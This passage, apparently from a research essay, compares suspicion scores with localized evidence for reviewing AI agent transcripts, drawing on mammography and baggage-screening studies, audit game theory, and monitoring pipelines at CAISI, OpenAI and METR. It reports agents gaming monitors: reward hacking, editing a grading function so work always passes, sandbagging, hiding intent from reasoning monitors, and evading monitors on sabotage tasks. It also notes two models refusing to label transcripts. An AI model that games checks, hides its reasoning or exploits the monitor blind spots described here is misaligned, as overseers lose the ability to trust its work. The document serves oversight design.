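Readers also recalled women more often when the mark was larger. For masses (lumps, as opposed to specks of calcium), they recalled 94% of cancers with a large mark and 71% of those with a small one. Among healthy women, they recalled 10% of those with a large mark for a mass and 5% of those with a small one. Larger marks therefore accompanied more correct recalls and more false alarms, and the same might be true of high suspicion scores beside step numbers.

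Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the absence of a mark had not misled readers, because the readers recalled 29 cancers that had no correctly placed mark. That number alone isn't enough to show this, since nobody knows how many they would have recalled if they had never expected marks. These readers had, however, trained with the software for two months. The share of cancers in their practice sets fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing false marks.

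### What newer software changed

The marks have become much more accurate. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, checked version 1.7.0 of Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. For all 126 cancers that Norwegian screening had detected and Transpara had scored 10, a mark matched the cancer's location in at least one of the two standard views. The marks also matched the location in 93 of the 120 cancers that screening had missed but Transpara had scored 10. Agent monitors are far less accurate. The best ones identify the right step in only about a quarter to two-thirds of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

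A correct mark wasn't always useful, though. Of the 93 missed cancers with a correct mark, the reviewing radiologists judged that only 25 showed an obvious abnormality or a subtle sign significant enough to consider a recall. They classed 37 as truly negative at screening, so a radiologist who followed the mark would probably have found nothing to act on. The reviewing radiologists knew where the cancer was when they judged the marks. Koch and colleagues also did not count the marks that fell on healthy tissue.

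Transpara's score also determined whether readers saw any marks. The project's set-up showed none for examinations scored 1 to 7, so readers had no marks to help them find the 26 cancers in that range, out of 949 that screening detected. The radiologists reviewed 24 of these and considered five visible.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested how seeing both the score and the marks affects radiologists. The mammograms came from 758 women in Sweden, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists split the first readings evenly, and a third did all the second readings. Two of the three then discussed any case that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, the radiologists repeated the process with Lunit's Insight MMG, which gave each examination a score from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious places scoring at least 10.

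| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciatto and colleagues, no software | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.49 |
| Ciatto and colleagues, marks | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, no software | 81% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, score and marks | 75% | 14% | 1.75 |
| Lunit's software alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 |

(The values of $d'$ follow from the published rates. The two studies used different mammograms, so only rows from the same study are comparable.)

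With the software, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and their average time to a decision fell from 21 seconds to 13. But they also missed more cancers overall, missing 39 that they had found without the software and finding 16 that they had missed without it. The older marks had raised recall rates, while the newer scores and marks lowered them toward the software's own.

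When the radiologists changed their minds, they nearly always switched from suspicious to not suspicious. The two first readers together did this 66 times and switched the other way twice, while the second reader did it 102 times and switched the other way 4 times. The first readers cleared 25 women with cancer this way, and the second reader cleared 32. The radiologists hardly ever dropped a finding they had considered definitely malignant, but the first readers dropped 30% of those with a middling rating and the second reader dropped 48%. Because a low score and an absence of marks appeared together, the experiment can't show which of the two reassured them.

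Half the women in this test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, so the error rates are hard to generalize. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Experts missed a much higher share of the cancers there than when they read the same 100 cases in a single session. Testing a monitor on transcripts full of planted faults will probably make reviewers more alert than they will be at work.

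### A frame around the bag or a box around the knife

The closest comparison between an alarm for a whole item and a mark on the suspected fault comes from airport security. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) had 140 people check X-ray images of cabin bags for prohibited items. Twenty had no help. Some of the others saw only an alarm indicating that a bag contained a prohibited item, some saw the item's exact location, and some could choose between the two or turn the help off.

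People who saw the location were clearly faster and better at detection. Letting people choose the kind of help brought no benefit, because they mostly picked their favorite setting and stayed with it. A more reliable system improved performance and increased trust.

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005), an earlier luggage experiment, compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the whole image. People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. Greater reliability helped them when the cue was a circle, but hardly at all when it was a border. This makes sense if people can check a circled object but can do little with a border except trust it or search the whole bag.

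Those who had used the circle also looked at the targets for longer. When Goh later took the aids away, people who had used one did better than people who had never used any, especially if they had used the more reliable circle. Beginners may therefore learn from marks what a fault looks like, at least when most of the marks are right.

Professionals may gain less from such help than novices do. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students. Half of each group could switch between no help, a frame around the bag and a box around the suspected gun or knife. The help raised the students' sensitivity ($d'$) but not the screeners', although the screeners followed its advice more often. The practiced fact-checkers in the DeepMind study also gained little from quoted evidence.

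None of these results rules out that a box makes screeners more likely to miss threats outside it. The 2019 paper warns of this risk and suggests that a frame around the whole bag might reduce it. The software in that experiment gave false alarms and sometimes boxed the wrong object in a bag with a weapon, but it always reacted when there was a weapon, so trusting a "No target" message could not cause a screener to miss one.

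### Three errors

These experiments involve three different errors, which a reviewer of agents could make as well:

| Error | What the monitor does | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong mark | Marks step 38, where the agent only opened the test file, as tampering | Reports step 38 as a violation |
| Missing an unmarked fault | Correctly marks the deletion at step 41 but not a leaked password at step 52 | Confirms the deletion and stops |
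| Treating the absence of marks as clearance | Marks nothing in the run | Passes the run without looking for a fault |

The errors can also occur together. If a monitor marks step 38 and the only fault is at step 41, a reviewer might wrongly blame the agent for step 38 and miss the fault at step 41. Another reviewer might correctly reject the mark but then conclude that the alarm was false and close the case. The second outcome could be common, because monitors often detect that a run failed but mark the wrong step.

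Changing the threshold for marks doesn't cure all three, since fewer marks mean fewer wrong ones to follow but more unmarked faults.

The third error is harder to avoid because the absence of a mark really is some evidence that nothing is wrong. With $p$, $r$ and $f$ again standing for the share of bad items, the recall and the false positive rate, the probability that an unmarked item is bad is

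$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

For example, Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, made sets of 1,000 mammograms in which 100 had a planted cancer. Twenty of those 100 had no mark, and neither did 675 of the 900 healthy ones. The chance of a cancer was 10% across the whole set, but 2.9% (20 out of 695) on mammograms without a mark. A reader could reasonably have been less suspicious of the unmarked images, but anyone who skipped them would have missed a fifth of the cancers.

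### Looking before the marks appear

Kunar had students with no medical training search these images to test when the marks should appear. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had a mark somewhere else and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy images had a mark. Only about 20% of the marked images had the mark on a cancer, close to the 15% precision in the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts.

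In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, Kunar and colleagues found that correct marks helped people find cancers. But people missed far more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or absent than when they had no software. Kunar suggests that a bright mark draws attention before people have formed their own judgment.

One remedy is to show the image without marks first. People who searched each mammogram before the marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and they did not raise more false alarms. Showing the marks only on request worked less well, because people asked for them in just 34% of trials.

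However, people may search less carefully at first if they know that marks will follow. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than people who knew they would get none. They relied on the second look to catch what they missed. Kunar's result suggests that the benefit outweighs this drawback, at least for students in a laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires mammogram readers to look at the image alone first. Ciatto's radiologists had also read each mammogram without marks, but they had done so at least a week earlier and weren't reminded of what they had written, so they couldn't hold on to their first judgment.

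Telling people more about the software may hurt their performance. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) varied the software's accuracy and whether people knew about it. Participants searched 200 mammograms, only 12 of which contained a planted cancer, and more transparency made their decisions worse. In the hotel-review experiment, stating the model's accuracy helped, but half of those reviews were fake. A team that wants to show a monitor's accuracy on the review screen should therefore test the effect with faults as rare as they are in its own transcripts.

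### From images to transcripts

The students in Kunar's experiment could recognize a planted cancer once they looked directly at it. But a reviewer of an agent's work can read a faulty step, such as a small edit that quietly disables a test, and still not see what is wrong. Looking at everything first would help less with such faults, and a good explanation might help more.

An image also fits on a screen, so the area outside a mark stays in view. If a reviewer clicks a link to step 41 of a long transcript, step 52 may never appear on the screen, and the reviewer can miss a fault there even if their attention hasn't narrowed. Transcripts probably also contain more such faults than scans do, since annotators found 7.6 errors per failed run in older agent benchmarks.

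On the other hand, the steps of a transcript depend on one another, unlike the parts of a suitcase. A reviewer who reads the deletion at step 41 may trace the failing test back to the misdiagnosis at step 12, or look ahead to see what the agent told the user at step 60. A mark could therefore help a reviewer find other faults. But the code reviewers mostly stayed near the AI's comments, which is a reason not to count on this.

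Radiologists look at every mammogram with or without software, so a mark can make them miss a cancer they would otherwise have found. But nobody would read most of a novel-length transcript even without marks. For long runs, it is fairer to compare what reviewers find using marks with what they would find if they spent the same time on steps chosen another way, such as at random. The marks would have to be very poor to do worse on the faults they are designed to catch, but they could easily do worse on a kind of fault that the monitor never marks.

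## Which kind of report is easier to game?

An AI agent's behavior, unlike a tumor, can change to suit the software that monitors it. An agent games a monitor when its behavior changes so that the monitor reports less wrongdoing, even though the agent does no less of it. This can happen without the agent intending it, because developers who train a model on a monitor's reports, or keep only the versions that get good ones, will favor whatever behavior produces good reports.

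No study seems to have directly compared how easily suspicion scores and localized evidence can be gamed, so the comparison has to rely on theory and on experiments about related questions.

### A number to lower or a claim to check

The theory of strategic classification deals with people who adapt to the rule that judges them. In the standard model, as *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) sets it out, a decision-maker chooses a rule, and the people it applies to can then change their features at a cost. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of loan applicants who open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores. A person with features $x$ switches to the features $x'$ that maximize

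$$f(x') - \lambda\,c(x,x')$$

where $f$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, $c$ is the cost of the change, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant will change if some change that leads to acceptance has $\lambda c$ below 2.

Some of these changes reflect better behavior rather than gaming. An applicant can also raise a credit score by paying off debts, and an agent can lower its suspicion score by not tampering with tests. A rule works well when good behavior is the easiest way to satisfy it.

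A suspicion score gives the agent's training a single number to lower, and the number doesn't show why it fell. If an agent's typical score falls from 0.83 to 0.40 after an update, a reviewer can't tell from the score whether the agent has stopped deleting tests or the monitor has stopped detecting the deletions. But anyone can compare the claim "Step 41: deletes a test" with the transcript. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, argue that explanations between AI agents become cheap talk unless they contain specific claims that the receiver can check. By that standard, a bare score is closer to cheap talk than a quotation from the transcript is.

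Localized evidence protects much better against false accusations than against false clearances. A reviewer can check the passages a monitor marks, but when gaming succeeds, the monitor typically marks nothing, and an empty list of marks is no easier to verify than a low score.

Localized evidence also creates a risk, because reviewers tend to look at the marked steps, so anything that influences the marks also influences what they read. A high suspicion score alone gives them no reason to read some steps over others.

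### Reading ten of the other 95 steps

One defense is for the reviewer to read some unmarked steps as well. Suppose the monitor marks 5 steps in a 100-step transcript, and the reviewer reads those 5 plus 10 chosen at random from the other 95. If there is a single unmarked fault, the reviewer has a 10/95 chance of reading it, or about 11%.

If ten of the 95 steps are chosen uniformly at random, the faulty step has a 10/95 chance of being among them, wherever it is. No other way of choosing ten steps guarantees a higher chance. The chances for the 95 steps must add up to 10, so if some steps have a better chance than 10/95, others have a worse one. The choice must be random because, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states, "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent."

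*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic problem by Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods. The inspected party can count the visits, so it knows when none are left. A reviewer who picks steps from a finished transcript avoids this weakness, because the agent has already acted.

Raising the 11% is expensive. If a step takes 30 seconds to read, and each of the 585 flagged transcripts in the earlier example has 100 steps, the costs are:

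| Unmarked steps read | Chance of reading the fault | Extra minutes per transcript | Extra hours for 585 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 5 | 49 |
| 24 | 25% | 12 | 117 |
| 48 | 51% | 24 | 234 |
| 86 | 91% | 43 | 419 |
| 95 | 100% | 47.5 | 463 |

Each extra step takes the reviewer another 30 seconds to read and adds about one percentage point to the chance of reading the fault. A reviewer who wants to be 90% sure of reading it has to read nearly everything.

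The reviewer must also recognize the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three. In general, if an auditor inspects $m$ of $n$ items and notices a fault in an inspected item with probability $d$, the chance of catching it at least once in $c$ audits is

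$$1-\left(1-\frac{d\,m}{n}\right)^c$$

With $d$ = 0.8, reading 10 of 95 steps at random catches an unmarked fault in a given run 8.4% of the time. If the agent commits the same fault in several runs, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 50% after eight runs and over 90% after 27. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find faults that an agent repeats, but a poor way to catch a one-time fault such as deleting a live database.

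It also limits the harm that misleading marks can do. A reviewer who ignored the marks and read 15 steps at random would have a 15% chance of reading the fault. If the monitor marks the fault with probability $q$, a reviewer who reads the 5 marked steps and 10 others has a chance of

$$q + (1-q)\frac{10}{95}$$

This chance is more than 15% whenever $q$ is above 5%, the rate at which five randomly placed marks would land on the fault. If the agent's behavior has changed so much that the monitor never marks the fault, the chance falls to 11%, or to zero for someone who reads only the marked steps. So if the reader also reads some steps at random, localized evidence adds little extra risk.

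### Can audits deter an agent?

An inspection game is between someone who may break a rule and an inspector who wants to avoid unnecessary inspections. Constant inspection would be wasted because nobody would break the rule, but breaking it would be safe if the inspector never inspected. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium, both inspections and violations happen some of the time.

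Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied this game to a model that solves problems and a second model that decides whether to audit the answers. Let $\Omega$ be what the first model gains from misbehaving, and $G$ the gap between its reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one. Let the auditor receive $K$ for a catch, pay $k$ for each audit, and pay $F$ for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

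$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{G} \qquad P(\text{good behavior}) = \frac{K-k}{K+F}$$

Doubling $G$ by making the penalty harsher leaves the amount of good behavior unchanged, because the auditor responds by auditing half as often. Good behavior increases when audits take less time, and localized evidence can shorten them. Suppose that a catch is worth 200 minutes of work and a false alarm wastes 20. If an audit takes 100 minutes because the auditor has to search for the fault, good behavior occurs 45% of the time. If a correct pointer cuts the audit to 10 minutes, it occurs 86% of the time. The advantage disappears if gaming makes the pointers wrong.

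These percentages show the direction of the effect, not what a real agent would do. Agarwal and colleagues note that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so they adjusted the rewards repeatedly during training. This reduced false answers on programming tests by up to 52% in a small open model. A company can also keep its auditor from relaxing by fixing the audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* finds that an inspector who can commit to a policy does better, which is a reason not to cut random reading just because recent rounds found nothing.

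A fixed rate may still be too low to deter anyone. Suppose a violation brings a gain $V$ when it succeeds and a loss $L$ when the reviewer catches it. The violation has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches $V/(V+L)$. A detection chance of 10/95 is therefore enough only if the loss is at least 8.5 times the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) likewise finds that everyone misreports below a certain audit budget.

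A suspicion score can reduce the need for routine audits. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models outside providers who run AI models for others and can lose a deposit if they cheat. Letting a suspicion score raise the audit rate cut the required rate of routine audits from 37% to 14.5%. When the audit rate responded more strongly to the score, the required rate fell to zero. These results assume that the score rises when someone cheats. A team that replaced all its random audits with the score might never learn that the score had stopped detecting cheating.

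There is little experimental evidence of deterrence. Bańka and Chudziak had one copy of GPT-4.1 play a trader and another play a risk manager who approved or rejected the trader's proposals. The trader attached four checkable claims to each proposal, and the manager audited 30% of the proposals. At most about 1% of approvals were bad, whether an audit covered one randomly chosen claim or all four. Bańka and Chudziak take this as a sign that spot checks discipline the trader. But the single-claim audits never caught anything, and with the standard payoffs, bad approvals also stayed below 1% without any audits, so the trader may have been honest most of the time anyway.

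An agent also pays no fine when an audit catches misconduct in its work. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behavior more likely. Random reading detects misconduct, but deters it only if audit results influence training or the agent has learned to act differently when it expects scrutiny.

### When the report trains the agent

Training a model on the monitor's output adds a penalty for behavior the monitor flags, but it also gives the model practice at evading the monitor. In 2025, OpenAI found that strong supervision of a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

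Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them, and penalized it when a monitor detected cheating. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern to exploit, so the model could not learn to cheat in ways that a simulated monitor was more likely to miss. Under the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

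A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, whichever kind of report it produces. The amount of information that reaches the model also matters. Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged answers from training, applying a fixed penalty above a threshold, and making the penalty proportional to the score. Stronger signals suppressed more cheating but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor.

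Once a model has been trained against a score, the score is a much less reliable sign of how the model behaves. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) repeated the same training, changing only the random starting point. The score was equally low in some runs where the model rarely cheated and in others where it almost always did.

None of these experiments trained a model against localized evidence. The nearest comparison is between outcome reward models, which score a whole answer, and process reward models, which score each step. The literature disagrees about which is harder to game. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates whole-answer rewards as the hardest, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates step rewards as harder, and *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models exploited both in different ways. The survey's argument doesn't transfer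 well to monitoring because it relies on checking the final answer against a known truth, which is usually unavailable for a suspicion score. Step rewards also differ from localized evidence because they come with no quotation or reason to check.

OpenAI uses one checker in training and another to review code for people. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the training checker tolerates more false alarms and can use extra information about the task, while the reviewer that people see has to interpret ambiguous code without overstating what the author intended. They also worry that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker might produce overcautious or stylized code that is harder to review. Because the checkers are separate, the agent earns no direct reward for satisfying the one that people rely on.

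Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the coding model has learned to game a reviewer built on the same underlying model. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in agent-written and human-written code. The rate was somewhat lower for agent-written code, but they still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, that rate could stay the same while the reviewer missed more and more of the agent's bugs.

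They also tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in agent-written code, and its performance on agent-written code fell faster as its computing time was reduced. That could be an early sign of gaming, but the agent's bugs may also be harder to find. The test also can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, which are the ones successful gaming would leave behind.

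### Independent monitors and private reports

If two monitors each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, only 4% of faults will get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which makes shared blind spots more likely. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer's company and test its claims about monitoring, including the claim that its monitors would detect a rogue agent.

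Monitors from different companies can still make the same errors. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other models not used in training fell by 30–34%. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, but a team should measure whether its monitors miss the same faults before treating them as independent.

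Localized evidence reveals more than a flag or a score, so keeping it from the monitored model matters more. A yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Naming one step out of 100 can carry 6.6 bits, and the quotation and reason also describe what the monitor noticed. Secrecy doesn't remove the incentive to game the monitor, however. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* points out that people who can't see a classifier still try to adapt to it. Developers can also pass on information from the reports without showing them to the model, if they repeatedly discard the versions of the model that attract the most flags.

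Withholding every report from a coding agent would also keep it from learning about bugs it needs to fix. A company could show the agent ordinary comments on its code and send reports of suspected misconduct only to investigators.

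## How do working systems combine scores with locations?

Some organizations that review agents on a large scale collect scores and locations together.

### Three reviewers and one average

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests AI models by giving agents tasks such as repairing software or finding security holes. Agents sometimes cheat on these tasks, and CAISI has run too many tests for its staff to read every transcript. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool CAISI built to help find these cases.

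Three different language models review each transcript. Their prompt lists the known ways to cheat on that particular test, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, plus a category for anything else. It also includes the agent's original grade and information about the intended solution, such as the correct repair or a working attack on a practice system, so the models can compare what the agent did with what it should have done. A company monitoring everyday work usually has no solution to compare against, because it gives agents work that nobody has done yet, such as repairing the discount code.

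For each category that applies, a model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag an "unintended solution," meaning that the cheating led directly to success on the task. The deleted test would qualify, because the agent got the remaining tests to pass only by removing the failing one.

The tool then combines the models' scores, and CAISI reported the detections whose average confidence was at least 5. With invented scores for the deleted test, that rule works like this:

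| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement | 9, message 41 | 8, messages 41 and 60 | 7, message 38 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Shared doubt | 5, message 41 | 5, message 41 | 5, message 41 | 5.0 | Yes |
| One confident model | 10, message 41 | 2, message 60 | 2, message 60 | 4.7 | No |

In the last row, one model identified the deletion with certainty, but two lenient models pulled the average below the threshold, so no one would read the message number it gave. Averaging is still a sensible default, since Apollo found that it evens out differences in how leniently models score. A team could make an exception when a single model is very confident and quotes an action that a program can find in the transcript. This would cause more false alarms, because a model can quote the transcript accurately and still give a mistaken reason for suspicion.

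A team copying this design also has to decide what to do when a model returns no score for a category. If one of the three models returns 9 and the other two return nothing, the average is 9 if missing scores are left out and 3 if they count as zero.

Message numbers can't be averaged meaningfully. If one model names message 38 and another names message 60, the average is message 49, where the agent may have been doing something harmless, such as tidying its formatting. The team can instead show the reviewer every message that any model named, or only those that at least two models named. Suppose that three models each name one message, that each is right half the time, and that their errors are independent. The longer list then includes the right message 87.5% of the time, and the shorter list includes it 50% of the time. However, the longer list may take up to three times as long to read,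 and the true gain would be smaller because real models share many of their mistakes.

### A tool for asking other questions

CAISI wrote its tool for one purpose, but Inspect Scout, which the British AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, lets a team ask its own question about a set of transcripts. Scout numbers the messages and turns a model's citations into links. A team could use it to get only a number for each transcript, or to get an explanation with links to specific messages, such as 41 and 60.

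CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI staff helped shape some of Scout's features. It also recommends a joint paper with the AI Security Institute and other evaluators, which describes designing and validating such a scanner as a loop in which the team tries the scanner, examines its mistakes and revises it. With localized evidence, that means checking the citations as well as the verdicts, since a scanner could be right about 95 of 100 transcripts and still link to the wrong message in half of them.

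The team should also check that the scanner reads system messages, which CAISI's tool includes and Scout leaves out by default.

### Severity at OpenAI

By March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of coding transcripts, and it had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from them in five months. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read in full. If the total was 20 million transcripts, the monitor raised one such alert per 20,000.

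Even if all of those alerts were false, the false positive rate at that level was at most about 0.005%. But a short list of alerts isn't evidence of high recall, because a monitor that flagged only the most obvious misconduct could produce an equally short one.

Ranking cases by severity as well as confidence can also change their order. Suppose one monitor report gives a 30% chance that an agent deleted a customer database, which would take 500 hours to restore, and another gives a 95% chance that an agent broke a formatting rule, which would take one hour to fix. A queue sorted by confidence alone would put the formatting report first. Multiplying each probability by the repair time puts the database report first, with an expected 150 hours of work compared with less than one for the formatting.

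In October, OpenAI listed four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. They seem to be ordered from probes, which need little compute and so can run widely, to agents, which need more but can follow a lead through several parts of a transcript. The human reviewer at the end presumably receives something closer to a case file than a single score.

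OpenAI has extended this kind of monitoring to its customers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, misalignment monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools. Inside the company, the monitors read complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning.

The same document shows why flag counts are hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI asked it to. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because the monitors had less evidence to work with, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because other alignment tests also favored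 Astra.

Reviewers have more trouble establishing an agent's motives when its reasoning reveals less. If the agent in the deleted-test example had written "I'll remove this so the suite passes," a monitor could quote that as evidence of intent. Without such a sentence, the monitor can quote only the command and the rule, which are enough to show a violation but not whether it was deliberate or a misunderstanding.

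### AI readers in an investigation

Investigators can't ignore harmless-looking transcripts as freely as a monitoring team can. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined a hack involving a swarm of AI agents and the company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments.

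METR used AI models for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. It warned in its report that these models were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

That problem affects the reasons in a monitor's report more than the quotations. Suppose the agent writes at step 40 that the failing test is obsolete, then deletes it at step 41. A monitor that accepts this account could quote the deletion accurately but describe it as routine cleanup. A program would confirm the quotation, and the reviewer would discover the mistake only by asking whether anything besides the agent's comment suggests the test was obsolete.

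Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on MALT, a collection of transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labeled for misbehavior. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass.

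Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A monitoring system has to treat a refusal as a missing score and send the transcript to another model, because counting it as a zero would clear a transcript that no one has judged.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The arithmetic supports the second conclusion only when misbehavior isn't too rare. If $\phi$ is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the estimated share of bad transcripts is

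$$\hat p = \frac{\phi - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a team believes that $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 1%, but $f$ is really 1.1%. If 10,000 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, the formula gives about 10,100, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 10 are bad, it gives about 122, roughly twelve times the true number.

### One queue, worked through

If a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens 100,000 transcripts, 10 of which are bad, it flags 9 bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would then find one bad transcript in about every 112 flagged.

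If reading a flagged transcript in full takes 10 minutes, the 1,009 transcripts take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks for one person. If the monitor also marks a passage in each one, and reading only that passage takes 2 minutes, the total is about 34 hours.

This saving also leads reviewers to miss some faults. Suppose the mark is right in 60% of the 9 bad transcripts in the queue. A reviewer who reads only the marked passages will see the fault in about 5 of them. The reviewer will close the other 4 after reading the wrong passage, even though their scores were high enough to put them in the queue.

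Reading the transcripts in full would take 134 more hours and catch 3.6 more bad ones, or about 37 hours for each. Whether that is worth the time depends on what the faults could do. It probably isn't for a deleted test, but it easily could be for an agent sabotaging safety research.

The team also has options between these extremes:

| What the team does | Hours | Bad transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
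| Reads all 1,009 in full | 168 | 9 |
| Reads only the marked passages | 34 | 5.4 |
| Reads 202 in full, chosen at random | 34 | 1.8 |
| Reads every marked passage, then 200 of the rest in full, highest scores first | 67 | 7.8 |
| Adds an automated check, then reads what remains in full | 18 | 8.1 |

(The fourth row assumes that those 200 transcripts contain two-thirds of the faults that the marks missed. The last row assumes that the check discards 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real faults. Every row assumes that reviewers recognize a fault when they read it.)

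The second and third rows take the same time, but reading the marks catches three times as many bad transcripts. In general, reading marks beats reading random transcripts in full if the share of marks that are right exceeds the time to read a mark divided by the time to read a transcript, which here is 2/10, or 20%. The best monitors in the localization benchmarks mostly exceed that threshold, though some only narrowly. For transcripts that take eight hours to read, the threshold falls to less than half a percent.

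Choosing transcripts by score instead of at random could reverse the result. If the 202 highest-scoring transcripts contained more than 60% of the bad ones, reading those in full would beat reading every mark. A team can test whether this holds for its own monitor by planting faults and checking where the affected transcripts rank.

The last row gives the best results for the reviewer time it takes, which may be why OpenAI puts several automated stages before its human reviewers. Once an automated check has cut the queue to 108 transcripts, reading only the marked passages would save another 14 hours but miss about three more faults. Teams with better filters therefore have less reason to let reviewers read only the marked passages, unless the transcripts are very long.

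The assumption about recognition is generous in every row. Experts in breast screening missed a higher share of cancers when cancers were rare, and faults are rare enough here, at one per 112 flagged transcripts, for the same thing to happen. The 1% false positive rate is also stricter than the 5% Hall and Thompson use to report their results. At 5%, with 80% recall, the monitor would flag about 5,000 harmless transcripts and 8 bad ones, and reading only the marks would take 167 hours.

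### What developers don't publish

Outsiders can't fill in the numbers in this calculation for a real company. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines what developers report about monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about using such monitors on their internal agents.

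Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person.

Those later stages can make a large difference. If $c$ is the share of an agent's work that the monitors cover, $r$ the share of bad transcripts they flag, $s$ the share of those that survive later filters, and $e$ the share of those that reviewers escalate, then the share of all bad transcripts that lead to a response is

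$$c \times r \times s \times e$$

Multiplying hypothetical values of 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% gives 48%. A company that published only the 90% figure would be describing its monitor accurately, even though more than half of the attacks would get no response.

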